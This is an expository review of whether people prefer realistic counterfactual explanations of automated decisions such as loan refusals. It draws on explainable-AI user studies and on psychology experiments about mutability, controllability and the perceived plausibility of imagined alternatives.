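# Whether People Prefer Realistic Counterfactual Explanations: Evidence from Psychology and from User Studies of AI

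## What counterfactual explanations are and what "realistic" can mean

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input to a decision would have had to differ to change the decision. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people, use these statements to explain individual decisions, such as a refused loan or a medical risk score. Many of them assume that a good counterfactual explanation should be realistic. Whether the people who receive the explanations agree is an empirical question, but it is hard to define because researchers use both "realistic" and "prefer" in several senses.

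The usual example of a counterfactual explanation is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." A causal explanation attributes the refusal to the £30,000 income without spelling out an alternative. The two kinds of explanation can have almost the same content. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023), for example, compares "if you had asked for a lower amount" with "because you asked for a high amount". The general definition in Wachter and colleagues combines both forms: the system gave score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values, with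 all others constant, it would have given score p′.

Lenders in the United States were giving something close to causal explanations long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the "principal reasons" that credit law requires after a refusal, usually no more than four, in phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender doesn't have to disclose how much more income would have been enough. It can even cite "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short or too long. A counterfactual explanation has to give both the direction and the size of the change that would have led to approval.

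The two forms can also pick out different facts. Official guidance suggests that lenders look for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just passed. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would get the applicant approved. If someone has a terrible repayment record and a slightly low income, a principal-reasons notice might therefore list the record, while a counterfactual might mention only the income.

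### Why AI researchers took them up

Counterfactual explanations are attractive partly because the recipient needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Even the deliberately small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for one demonstration had 941 adjustable weights. They saw little hope of conveying the logic of a full-sized network to a layperson, and they pointed out that firms have commercial reasons to keep it private. A counterfactual avoids the problem because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, such as income. Wachter and colleagues thought this was enough to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again.

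The recipient of a counterfactual explanation may have no access to the model, but the algorithm that produces the explanation needs at least some. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) sorts more than fifty methods partly by the access they require. Many only submit inputs and read the outputs. Others, including the method of Wachter and colleagues, use the model's gradients, which measure how the output changes as each input changes, and some need the whole model.

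Findings from psychology also made counterfactual explanations attractive. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always have an alternative in mind. A refused loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approved it. The answer is a contrastive explanation, a term that writers on AI often treat as a synonym for "counterfactual explanation". But *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes, and a counterfactual explanation as one that explores which small changes to the input would lead to another outcome. This distinction is less clear when only two outcomes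 are possible, as for most loans.

Counterfactual explanations also resemble the "if only" thoughts that people have after something goes wrong. A student who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" has the start of a plan. Celar and Byrne note, however, that such everyday thoughts mostly concern a person's own decisions, and that psychologists know much less about how people understand counterfactuals about somebody else's. A refused borrower may therefore not respond to a counterfactual explanation as the student does. Celar and Byrne also report that in diary studies people produce fewer counterfactual explanations than causal ones. On the theory they favour, people reading a causal explanation at first picture only the actual situation, whereas people reading a counterfactual picture both the actual situation and the alternative. Picturing both gives them more information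 but takes more mental effort.

So the resemblance to everyday reasoning is a reason to test counterfactual explanations on people, but it doesn't show that they work. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that not all counterfactuals help human comprehension equally. Miller complained that most work in the field relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

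### Four meanings of "realistic"

Suppose a 41-year-old nurse who earns £30,000 and has held her job for two years asks for a £10,000 loan, and the bank's model rejects her application. An explanation of the rejection can be realistic in at least four senses.

A counterfactual can be realistic in the sense of being close to the facts. If a rejected applicant would have got the loan by asking for £9,500, the explanation changes little about her situation. The nearest counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses the decision, by whatever measure of distance the designer has chosen. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the vast majority of existing work still defines a counterfactual this way, as the closest alternative input with a different outcome. Wachter and colleagues, who borrowed the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy, already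 had doubts about relying on closeness alone. They wrote that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, and that relevance also depends on the mutability of a fact (here, how open it is to change) and on the real-world probability of the change.

A counterfactual can also be realistic in the sense that the altered applicant is typical of real cases. A nurse who earns £45,000 a year and has savings typical of that income resembles many of the bank's existing borrowers, but a 41-year-old with thirty-five years in the same job does not. A program can score this resemblance using the model's training data, and "data plausibility" is a convenient name for the score. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, use "plausibility" in this sense, to mean whether the recommended profile is realistic among favourable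 outcomes. They deliberately leave it out of their definition of recourse, the actions a person can take to get an unfavourable automated decision reversed.

In a third sense, a counterfactual is realistic if the alternative was likely to have happened, given this applicant's own history. If the hospital offered the nurse extra shifts last spring and she turned them down, she came close to earning more, but if she was on a fixed pay scale with no overtime, a higher income was unlikely, however many of the bank's customers earn £45,000. Perceived plausibility is how far people judge that an imagined alternative could really have happened. The bank's records don't include shifts she declined, so a score computed from them cannot distinguish the two cases.

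Lastly, a change can be realistic in the sense that this person can carry it out, which researchers call actionability. The nurse can ask for a smaller loan tomorrow. Actionability concerns what she can do from now on, so a likely change to the past may not be actionable. She could well have avoided missing a payment in March, but she cannot change that now. Karimi and colleagues distinguish facts that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance, from facts that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score that rises when debts are paid regularly, and from facts that never change, such as birthplace. These categories are still coarse. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) observes that early methods ruled out changes that are impossible for everyone, like a lower age or a different race, and that this does not make the remaining suggestions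 feasible for a particular individual. Someone may also be able to make either of two changes but not both.

A single change can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose that the model marks down applicants over 40. An age of 39 is very close to the nurse's actual age, and the bank has presumably approved plenty of 39-year-olds with records like hers, but she cannot become younger. An algorithm that looks only for the nearest counterfactual will return changes like this unless somebody rules them out. Wachter and colleagues found a starker case with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. To get an average prediction, one black student would have needed to score 33.5 on the exam and be white. This is worthless as advice but valuable as grounds for contesting the prediction, because it shows that the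 prediction depends on race. Before the researchers restricted race to the two codes used in the data, their algorithm had also proposed fractional and negative values for it, which were close to the original numbers but not typical of anyone.

Karimi and colleagues give an example of a counterfactual that is typical but not actionable. A doctoral student from the Middle East is denied a US visa for a conference, while students from other countries with the same field and academic record get one. A profile with another birthplace is therefore plausible, but the student cannot change where they were born. Conversely, someone can take a series of feasible steps and end up with a combination of features so unusual that the model fails to classify it with confidence.

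It is hard to judge from an explanation alone whether a person can act on it successfully. Even a change that sounds doable, such as "earn $5,000 more," can fail depending on how the person makes it. Barocas and colleagues consider a lending model that uses both income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job gets the higher income but resets their length of employment, and may be rejected again. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both measures and may need less than the extra $5,000. The explanation is correct about the model only if everything else stays constant, which seldom happens when people act. Karimi and colleagues therefore separate the question of which profile would have won the loan from the question of which actions would have produced that profile. Answering the second question requires knowing how the facts about a person affect one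 another, which the lending model alone does not supply.

### Four kinds of evidence for a "preference"

"Prefer" needs the same care, since researchers draw conclusions about preference from at least four kinds of observation.

Some studies look at what people produce. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) gave participants handwritten digits and doodles that an AI system had misclassified and had them edit the images to create their own counterfactual explanations. Their edits were larger than the minimal ones that algorithms make, and brought the images closer to a prototype, a typical example of the other class. The paper concludes that people "prefer" such explanations. This is plausible, but the participants were making explanations, not choosing between finished ones. Someone with a drawing tool may produce a clean, typical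 8 simply because it is easier to think of than the smallest change that would work.

Other studies ask people to rate explanations or choose among them, which is the most direct reading of "prefer". Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, collected ratings on several dimensions of quality and related them to the standard computed scores. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that participants favoured the closest explanation in 63.81% of cases. The sample is small, but a mismatch in over a third of cases is at least a reason not to treat closeness and preference as the same thing.

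Explanations can also be compared by how much people learn from them. This is measured as objective understanding, which is how accurately people predict a system's decisions on new cases, regardless of how well they feel they understand it. Celar and Byrne showed 177 participants 16 decisions by an AI system, each with an explanation, and asked how helpful each explanation was. The participants then predicted the system's decisions on 16 new cases without any explanations. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the counterfactuals did not make their predictions any more accurate, so whether counterfactuals showed an advantage depended on the measure.

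Finally, researchers can look at which explanations people act on successfully, by checking whether a refused applicant who receives one changes something, applies again and gets the loan. High ratings and good predictions do not guarantee this. The applicant who changes jobs to earn $5,000 more may have liked the explanation and understood it perfectly, and still be refused.

Four meanings of "realistic" and four kinds of evidence combine to give sixteen different questions, and a result on one may not hold for another. For example, people might rate likely alternatives highly but succeed more often with merely actionable ones.

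### How rarely researchers tested methods on people

For several years there was little evidence. Papers on the subject often open with the percentage of counterfactual methods that had been tested on users, given as about 7% in one paper, fewer than 20% in another, and 21% in a third. All of these figures come from one survey of 100 methods, published by Mark Keane and colleagues in 2021, which made several counts.

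| What the survey counted | Result | How later papers restate it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a user study of any kind | 36 of 117 (31%) | Delaney and colleagues: 31%, but as 36 of 127 |
| Papers that tested a specific method on users | 21% | Celar and Byrne: apparently the source of "fewer than 20%" of almost 120 papers |
| Papers that compared one method with another on users | 7 of 100 (7%) | Delaney and colleagues: about 7% "tested on users" |

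The 21% seems to be 25 of the full 117 papers, though elsewhere the survey gives the same 25 as a share of its 100 methods, or 25%. Celar and Byrne describe their figure as the share of papers with any test of how users understood the explanations. But the survey's own count of papers with any user study is higher, at 31%, so the 21% more likely comes from the narrower count of method tests. The 7% has been described less consistently. The survey first presents it as the share of papers that compared methods with each other, then a few lines later as the share that tested the detailed properties of their methods. The abstract by Delaney and colleagues shortens this to methods "tested on users". *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) preserves the meanings of both figures, reporting that 21% included user evaluations and 7% used them to benchmark different algorithms.

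The 7% is the relevant figure for the question of realism. Many of the other studies compared counterfactual explanations with no explanation. Such a study can show that people do better with an explanation than without one, but not that a realistic explanation works better than an unrealistic one, because it doesn't compare the two kinds.

The counts stop at 2021, and researchers have run more user studies since, but the habit of evaluating methods by computed scores has persisted. Liedeker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers rarely validate the common measures against human judgments. The same year, Sabu and colleagues used experiments on three standard tabular data sets and a collection of handwritten digits to support their claim that their method gives plausible and diverse recommendations.

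## Which facts people change when they imagine things turning out differently

When people imagine a better outcome to a bad event, they change only a few of the facts that led up to it, and they mostly agree on which. Psychologists use the term "mutability" for how readily people change a fact. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, links mutability to the availability of an alternative, including how easily that alternative comes to mind.

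Mutability matters to designers of counterfactual explanations. If people who were refused a loan already think "if only I had asked for less", an explanation with the same content may seem natural to them. But most of the experiments record the alternatives people produce, usually about a character in a short story, rather than the ones they prefer to receive.

### Unusual events

In the best-known experiment, from *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), participants read about a Mr Jones who has a car accident on his way home from work. In one version he left earlier than usual and drove his regular route. In the other he left at the usual time but took a scenic route. When participants imagined how he could have avoided the accident, those who read about the early departure tended to change the time, and those who read about the scenic route tended to change the route.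 The result depended on which fact was unusual that day. It can't be due to routes being generally easier to change than times, because both versions mention a time and a route.

Two cars collide only if they reach the same place at the same moment, so a short delay anywhere on the journey would have saved Mr Jones. The accident itself therefore gives people no reason to change the unusual fact rather than another.

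Kahneman and Miller (1986) offered an explanation in *Norm Theory*. They proposed that an event brings to mind similar experiences and imagined alternatives, and that people judge how normal the event is by comparing it with these rather than with expectations they had worked out beforehand. Driving the scenic route reminds people of all their drives by the regular route, so they can easily imagine having taken it, whereas driving the regular route mostly reminds them of other drives like it. People therefore find it easier to imagine an unusual event as a normal one than a normal event as an unusual one.

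The theory also predicts that people will feel worse about a misfortune with an unusual cause, because a better alternative comes to mind more easily. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, tested this prediction by repeating three classic experiments in two preregistered studies with 684 participants in total, and reported a successful replication. They measured regret, so their result supports the theory's claim about emotions more directly than its claim about which facts people change.

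In norm theory, Kahneman and Miller distinguished the norms for a category, which people build from examples of it, from the norms that a particular event evokes. A data plausibility score computed from a bank's past customers is something like a category norm, and it misses the norms that the nurse's own working history would evoke.

Later experiments found limits to the effect of unusual events. If readers learn that Mr Jones took the scenic route to collect medicine for his sick wife, they no longer focus on the route. The outcome also matters. *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality* (Xie and Beck, 2022) describes an experiment in which an outstanding student either passed or failed an exam after both ordinary events, such as the usual nerves, and unusual ones, such as a mother's sudden illness. Participants focused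 on the unusual events only when the student failed, an outcome that was itself unusual.

A more serious difficulty is that the usual action in these stories would also have led to a better outcome. If Mr Jones had taken his regular route, he would have got home. Dixon and Byrne (2011), in *"If only" counterfactual thoughts about exceptional actions*, used a card game to separate whether an action was usual from whether it would have worked out better. Their character Peter has good cards and can bet €10, €20 or €30, but usually bets €10. One of his three opponents matches only €10 bets, another goes up to €20, and the third matches any bet, so a higher bet drives some of them out of the game. In each experiment Peter makes one of the two unusual bets, and the researchers varied who held the best cards. Participants completed Peter's thought, "things could have been different if...".

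The table shows the answers of participants who did not have to work out Peter's best bet first. There were 30 of them in each of the first four experiments and 36 in the last. Most of the remaining answers were about things such as Peter's luck or his cards.

| What Peter did | Bet with the better prospects, in hindsight | Changed it to his usual €10 | Changed it to the other unusual bet |
|---|---|---|---|
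| Bet €20 and lost | €10 (a smaller loss) | 43% | 10% |
| Bet €20 and lost | €10 (a smaller loss) or €30 (a possible win) | 50% | 40% |
| Bet €20 and lost | €30 (a certain win) | 10% | 67% |
| Bet €30 and lost | €10 (a smaller loss) | 50% | 20% |
| Bet €30 and won | €20 (possibly a bigger win) | 19% | 53% |

The first row reproduces the classic effect, and the third reverses it. In the third, the opponent with the best cards would have stayed out of a €30 game, so the larger bet would have won. The reversal is striking because only 6% of another 30 participants chose €30 when asked to name Peter's best bet before learning the result. Once they knew how the cards had fallen, 57% of the same participants wished he had bet €30. Dixon and Byrne concluded that people look for the change that would have brought a better outcome, and that unusualness has no separate influence once the outcome is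 accounted for.

These were small groups, mostly of students, and in everyday life people seldom know what would have happened if they had acted differently. But a counterfactual explanation supplies that knowledge. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her with an income of £45,000. Every counterfactual it could offer her also leads to approval, so the second row, where either change could have helped, is probably the closest comparison. Participants in that experiment split fairly evenly between the usual and the unusual bet. This gives little support to the idea that people insist on a return to normal, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out a mild preference for it.

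### Controllable choices

People also tend to change what somebody could have controlled. In the classic experiment (Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo, 1991), a man gets home late to find his wife dying of a heart attack. Several things have delayed him, including a flock of sheep in the road and his own decision to stop for a drink. Removing any one of the delays would have got him home sooner, but participants mostly imagined him not stopping for the drink.

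This tendency can override the preference for normal events. Dixon and Byrne note that people will undo a man's habitual stop at a bar, even though going straight home would have been unusual for him. McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, also found that people change controllable actions they consider inappropriate more than those they consider appropriate. Readers may therefore undo the stop at the bar partly because they disapprove of it.

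An event's controllability is also easy to confuse with its causal role. The driver who hits Mr Jones causes the accident, whereas Mr Jones's choice of route only makes it possible. Psychologists call such a condition an enabler, and it is often the thing the victim controls. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) wrote stories that separately varied whether the cause and the enabler were controllable. When only one of them was controllable, participants undid that one more often, whether it was the cause or the enabler, so people do respond to control itself.

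The form of the explanation also affects which facts people cite. Deighan and Byrne (2025) used a story about a woman who can win some chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She chooses between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy multiplication, such as 7 × 3, and the other a hard one, such as 67 × 83. She picks the hard one and fails. Participants completed one of two sentences to give the best explanation she could offer. When the sentence began "it wouldn't have happened if", they mostly said that she should have chosen the other envelope. When it began "it happened because", they cited things outside her control, such as the time limit, the lack of pen and paper or her poor mathematics, as often as things within it.

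Byrne argues that people consider the same possibilities in both cases but choose from them differently. To explain why something happened, they look for a strong cause that goes along with the outcome, like the shortage of time. To explain what could have happened instead, they look for the fact that is easiest to replace, and the unchosen envelope is a ready replacement. The same account covers car accidents with a drunk driver, where people say that the driver caused the crash but that the victim would have been safe if he had taken his regular route.

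This result complicates the comparison between causal and counterfactual explanations of AI decisions. In the experiment by Celar and Byrne, both kinds of explanation cited the same fact, such as the size of the loan, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording. But people explaining things to each other would often cite different facts in the two forms, perhaps a low income after "because" and the size of the loan after "if". An experiment with matched content can't show whether that difference is useful to the listener.

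### Near misses, actions and first causes

People are also more likely to think of alternatives when something nearly turned out differently. In one experiment that Xie and Beck describe, a traveller arrives at the airport an hour after his plane was due to leave. Some participants read that it left on time, and others that it left late, five minutes before he got there. The second group was more likely to write down counterfactual thoughts. In a similar experiment, a man forgets to buy insurance and a fire then breaks out in his flat. Readers were more likely to attribute "if only" thoughts to him if the fire came after three days than after six months.

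Experiments show that people are more likely to think "if only" after a near miss, when the actual outcome was close to the one they hoped for. An applicant who scores one point below a bank's cut-off has had a near miss, and she will often need only a small change to be approved. But the experiments don't establish whether she would think of the smallest change, so they aren't evidence that people favour the nearest counterfactual.

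Van Hoeck, Watson and Barbey (2015) make a more direct case for small changes. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* reviews the psychological literature and argues that when people imagine alternatives, they keep to the "nearest possible world", the one that needs the fewest independent changes and fits as well as possible with what came before. An algorithm that only minimises distance may meet the first requirement but not the second, as with the 41-year-old who has spent thirty-five years in the same job.

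People usually find it easier to imagine changing an action than a failure to act. For example, they judge that an investor who loses money after switching her shares to a different company will feel more regret than one who loses money after deciding to keep her shares. It is unclear how much this matters for loans. Asking for £10,000 is an action, but most facts in an application, such as age or income, are neither actions nor failures to act.

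Which event people change also depends on its position in a sequence. Byrne reports that people tend to change the first event when each event causes the next, and the most recent when events merely follow one another in time. Suppose a borrower misses a payment, the missed payment lowers her credit score, and the low score leads to a refusal. Byrne's finding suggests she would think "if only I had made that payment". An algorithm that treats the score as just another input may propose a higher score without changing the missed payment. Its suggestion is correct about the lending model, but it changes the last cause in the chain instead of the first.

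### What people infer from hearing a counterfactual

If unusual and controllable events prompt counterfactual thoughts, somebody who hears a counterfactual might infer that the event was unusual or controllable. To test this, Xie and Beck took the stories about the plane, the fire, the delayed husband and the car accident from the classic experiments, and removed the detail that normally prompts people to think of alternatives. They added either a counterfactual comment ("I should have left earlier") or a plain statement about what had happened, and asked participants to guess the missing detail.

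In the first experiment, 42 students each read both versions of a story and chose which character had come closer to the better outcome. In the plane story, 33 chose the man who had spoken counterfactually, and in the fire story 34 did. For control, 47 of 49 students thought that the husband who spoke counterfactually had chosen to go to a bar and that the sheep had delayed the other man. In the car accident story, 85 of 120 students inferred from a counterfactual comment by the driver's wife that he had taken an unusual route. It made no detectable difference whether a character uttered one counterfactual or several.

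The inference about closeness was fragile. In another experiment, 80 students each read only one version of a story, always with a counterfactual in it, and judged whether the event had been close. Of the 80, 52 said that it had for the fire but only 27 for the plane, and some explained that planes usually leave on time. The effect in the first experiment may therefore depend on seeing the two comments side by side. The experiments on control and unusualness also used such pairs, and nobody checked whether those results hold without them. All the participants were psychology students at one British university, and most were women. They had to choose one of two answers, which can make a slight hunch look like a firm belief.

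Even so, the results for control suggest that counterfactual explanations may convey blame that nobody intended. An algorithm may select "if your income had been £45,000" simply because income has a large effect on the score. If a refused applicant reads those words as she would if a friend had said them, she may think they imply that her income was up to her. Xie and Beck's stories were about people commenting on human misfortunes, so it is a guess whether people would draw the same inference from a bank's software.

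### Readers and people who have failed themselves

The evidence so far for controllability comes from people who read about somebody else. *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues, 2007) compared such readers with people who went through the same events. Across eight studies, readers undid a character's failure by imagining that she had chosen a different problem, for example by picking the other envelope. Participants who had made the choice and failed themselves changed features of the problem instead. They thought they would have succeeded with more time, or with a pencil and paper.

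Girotto and colleagues reported that the difference did not depend on motivation, which counts against the explanation that people who fail make excuses for themselves. Four later studies support this finding. In *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (2011), Girotto and others added a group who watched another person choose the harder task and fail. These observers had no failure of their own to excuse, yet they imagined other ways of solving the problem, as the people who had performed the task did. The researchers suggested that watching or performing a task engages attention more than reading about it does. If they are right, what people imagine depends on whether they witnessed the event or read a summary of it, rather than on whether it happened to them or to someone else.

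People also seem to focus on uncontrollable facts only when they think about the past. Ferrante, Girotto, Stragà and Walsh (2013) gave people a task that they failed, and then had them complete either "things would have been better if..." or "things will be better for me in the next game if...". Participants mentioned something they could control, such as how hard they concentrated, in 43% of the thoughts about the past and 78% of the thoughts about the next game.

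A refused applicant is like the person who did the sum, because she made the application and received the refusal herself. But most of what psychologists know about controllability comes from studies of readers, as does some of the evidence about AI explanations. The participants in Celar and Byrne's experiment, for example, read about decisions that did not affect them. A reader of the nurse's story might say that she should have asked for a smaller loan. The nurse herself may be more likely to think that the bank's rules are too strict, or that it should have taken her savings into account. She might still find advice about the size of the loan useful, but it may not match what she was already thinking.

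This comparison calls for caution because the tasks in these experiments took minutes, had trivial prizes, and gave participants no chance to prepare, whereas an applicant has had months or years to save money or pay off debts. When people have had longer to prepare, they do sometimes imagine having acted differently. McCrea (2008) found that students who had failed an exam and admitted to studying little tended to think they would have done better if they had studied more.

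### Whether counterfactual thoughts prepare people to act

The difference between readers and participants bears on a dispute about why people think counterfactually. The most prominent answer is Epstude and Roese's (2008) functional theory, which holds that such thoughts serve mainly to manage and improve behaviour. A failure prompts a person to think of what they might have done differently. From that thought the person forms an intention, such as to start revising earlier, which changes what they do next time. Epstude and Roese later added a less specific route, in which thinking about a better outcome makes people try harder.

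If this theory is right, counterfactual explanations of refusals have an advantage, because they supply the kind of thought that people already use to improve. Several findings fit the theory. People produce more counterfactuals after failures than after successes, and readers focus on what a character could control. Xie and Beck cite an experiment in which thinking counterfactually improved people's performance on two physical tasks. Van Hoeck and colleagues concluded from their review that counterfactual thoughts increase persistence and performance when a similar situation will recur and the person believes that a better result is achievable.

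They found no such benefit when there was nothing to improve. Among women who had received a breast cancer diagnosis three to four months earlier, those who thought more about how things could have gone better were also more distressed. This is a correlation, and distress may well cause the thoughts. But it is a reason to be cautious about giving someone a counterfactual that depends on a fact they cannot change, at least if the aim is to help them do better next time.

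The theory does not explain well how people think after they fail at something themselves. Because they stand to gain from a plan, the theory predicts that they above all should think about what they can control. In 2017 a team that overlapped with Ferrante's tested this prediction in three experiments. In the first, 126 students in Venice spent three minutes looking for words in a grid of letters. The researchers then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly, and said they would soon play again. Among the students who believed they had failed, 35% of those who thought about the past game began with a controllable change, compared with 77% of those who thought about the next one.

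The students may have seen through the false feedback, but the gap after failure was even wider in the second experiment, where participants received accurate results. In that experiment, 199 American adults recruited online had 20 seconds to put five people in order of height from a few clues. Among those who failed, 9% started with something controllable when imagining a different past, compared with 61% when imagining the future.

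The third experiment, with 181 people and a 15-second limit, tested whether participants couldn't think of anything useful about the past. The researchers gave an extra instruction to some of those who failed, asking them for counterfactuals that would help either themselves or somebody else do better on a similar task.

| What participants who had failed had to imagine | First thought was about something controllable |
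|---|---|
| How the past attempt could have gone better | 15% |
| The same, in a way that would help them next time | 72% |
| The same, in a way that would help another person | 68% |
| How the next attempt could go better | 79% |

People could evidently think of useful counterfactuals but didn't mention them until they had a reason to. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that counterfactual thoughts exist mainly to supply specific plans. It isn't evidence against the idea that such thoughts raise motivation in general, which is much harder to test.

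The researchers tentatively suggested that people use these thoughts to save face, since "I would have won if there had been more time" is a respectable excuse. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that motivation made no difference. It also doesn't explain why participants who succeeded thought mostly about uncontrollable facts too, since people who say they would have done worse with less time aren't excusing anything. Van Hoeck and colleagues suggest instead that people imagine changes to the task when they don't believe they could have succeeded at it by acting differently.

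The percentages also depend on what counts as controllable. The researchers classed "if I had trained more in this sort of quiz" as uncontrollable, because the next round was about to start and nobody had time to train. For a loan applicant, the equivalent thought might be "if I had saved more", and she may have a year to save before she applies again. Under a definition suited to her situation, more of her thoughts about the past would count as useful.

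Petrocelli and co-authors (2012) argued that habitually blaming the problem makes people less likely to change what they do. But counterfactuals about things people can control don't always help either. The same researchers found that students who got a practice exam question wrong and thought "if I had read the answers more carefully" were less likely to go on and study that topic. The thought let them believe that they already knew the material.

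## How people judge whether an imagined alternative is plausible

The nurse whose bank refused her a £10,000 loan can imagine having worked extra shifts or having won the lottery the week before. Either would have improved her finances, but she will probably think that only the shifts could really have happened. Perceived plausibility is a person's judgment of whether an alternative could really have happened, which is separate from how easily she thinks of it and from whether it would have changed the bank's decision.

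Psychologists have proposed several bases for judging whether an alternative is plausible: how easy it is to imagine, how similar it is to what happened, and how likely it was given the causes at work. These usually go together, because a small and likely change also tends to be easy to imagine, so the most informative studies separate them.

### Ease of imagining

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how plausible an alternative is by how easily they can imagine it, which they called the simulation heuristic. Their evidence includes the original version of the airport story, in which participants thought that a man who missed his plane by five minutes would feel more regret than one who missed his by 30. *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity* (Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017) summarises Kahneman and Tversky's explanation: people can more easily imagine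 the man with the narrow miss catching his plane, so that outcome seems more plausible and missing the plane hurts more.

The missed-plane story is only indirect evidence for this, because participants judged regret and the researchers inferred how plausible they found each alternative. People who judged plausibility purely by similarity to what happened would give the same answers, because catching a plane that left five minutes ago is closer to what happened than catching one that left half an hour ago.

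Kahneman and Tversky also sorted imagined changes by direction, according to De Brigard's *Counterfactual Thinking* (2025). A "downhill" change removes something unlikely, an "uphill" change adds something unlikely, and a "horizontal" change swaps one event for another that was equally likely. If the nurse's savings are low because her boiler exploded, imagining an intact boiler is downhill and imagining a lottery win is uphill. People prefer downhill changes, which fits their habit of undoing exceptional events. The usual explanation is that downhill changes are easier to simulate, but they also lead to more likely situations, so this preference doesn't separate the effect of ease from that of likelihood either.

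### Similarity to what happened

The main alternative to ease is similarity to the actual world, an idea from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis argued that, roughly, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds where A happens and which otherwise resemble the actual world as closely as possible. For example, "if the nurse had asked for £9,500, the bank would have approved her" is true if the bank approves her in a world where she asks for £9,500 and her income, the lending model and everything else stay the same as far as possible.

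Lewis was explaining what counterfactual statements mean. Stanley and colleagues turned his comparison into a psychological hypothesis that people find an imagined event more plausible the more it resembles what actually happened. They tested this on people's own memories rather than stories about strangers. Each participant described 17 bad and 17 good events from the past five years. A week later, they had 12.5 seconds to imagine each event going either better or worse. One student, who had tripped over a backpack in a chemistry lecture, imagined jumping over it. The next day, participants imagined the same alternatives again and rated each on seven-point scales for plausibility, similarity to the real event and ease of imagining.

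Among the 44 participants whose data the researchers analysed, similarity correlated with plausibility at about 0.41, whether the alternative was better or worse than the real event. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Ease correlated less strongly with plausibility, at 0.22 for better alternatives and 0.15 for worse ones. Similarity and ease each helped to predict plausibility when the researchers considered them together, but their best statistical models explained only 24% of the variation in plausibility for better alternatives and 18% for worse ones.

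This study is correlational, so it can't show that similarity makes an alternative seem plausible. The same people gave all the ratings in one session, and someone who already thinks an alternative is plausible may rate it as similar for that reason. The researchers also pooled roughly 650 ratings of each kind, so participants who give high numbers on every scale would produce some correlation even if the judgments were unrelated. But this should inflate the correlation for ease too, so it is less likely to explain why similarity was more strongly correlated with plausibility than ease was.

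A refused loan is most like the bad events that participants imagined going better. The correlation between similarity and plausibility was lowest for these alternatives, at 0.33. Participants rated them as much less similar to the real event than improvements to good events were (2.86 against 3.99), but almost as plausible (4.17 against 4.31). This suggests that similarity to what happened was not the only thing that made improvements to bad events seem plausible.

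De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) later provided experimental evidence for similarity in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, which reports seven studies with 6,405 people in total. The studies confirmed that perceived similarity predicts plausibility. People who attended to the differences between an imagined world and the actual one thought the imagined world less similar and tended to find events in it less plausible, while attending to what the two worlds had in common had the opposite effect. This is better evidence that similarity matters, although thinking about differences could also lower plausibility by reminding people of obstacles.

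If the effect extends to explanations of decisions, wording could affect how plausible a counterfactual seems. A bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that "your income would have had to be £15,000 higher", or that "with everything else in your application as it is, an income of £45,000 would have been enough". The second describes the same change but also draws attention to what stays the same.

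An alternative can also resemble things that have happened to other people. In *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, Goulding and Friedman (2021) gave Americans a list of 80 events that ranged from the ordinary, such as eating an apple, to the impossible, such as eating lightning for dinner. One group of 56 rated whether each event could ever happen in real life. Another group of 64 rated whether they had heard of that event, or a similar one, happening. The two groups' average ratings for the events had a correlation of 0.92. Much of this correlation was inevitable because many of the events were plainly familiar or plainly impossible. For the other 18 events, the correlation was 0.61.

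Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain this result. But the result is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't show that any individual decides what is possible by searching for similar cases. The experimental evidence Goulding and Friedman cite comes from children. Four- to six-year-olds usually deny that someone could own a pet zebra, but they accept it more often after learning that somebody owns a pet elephant.

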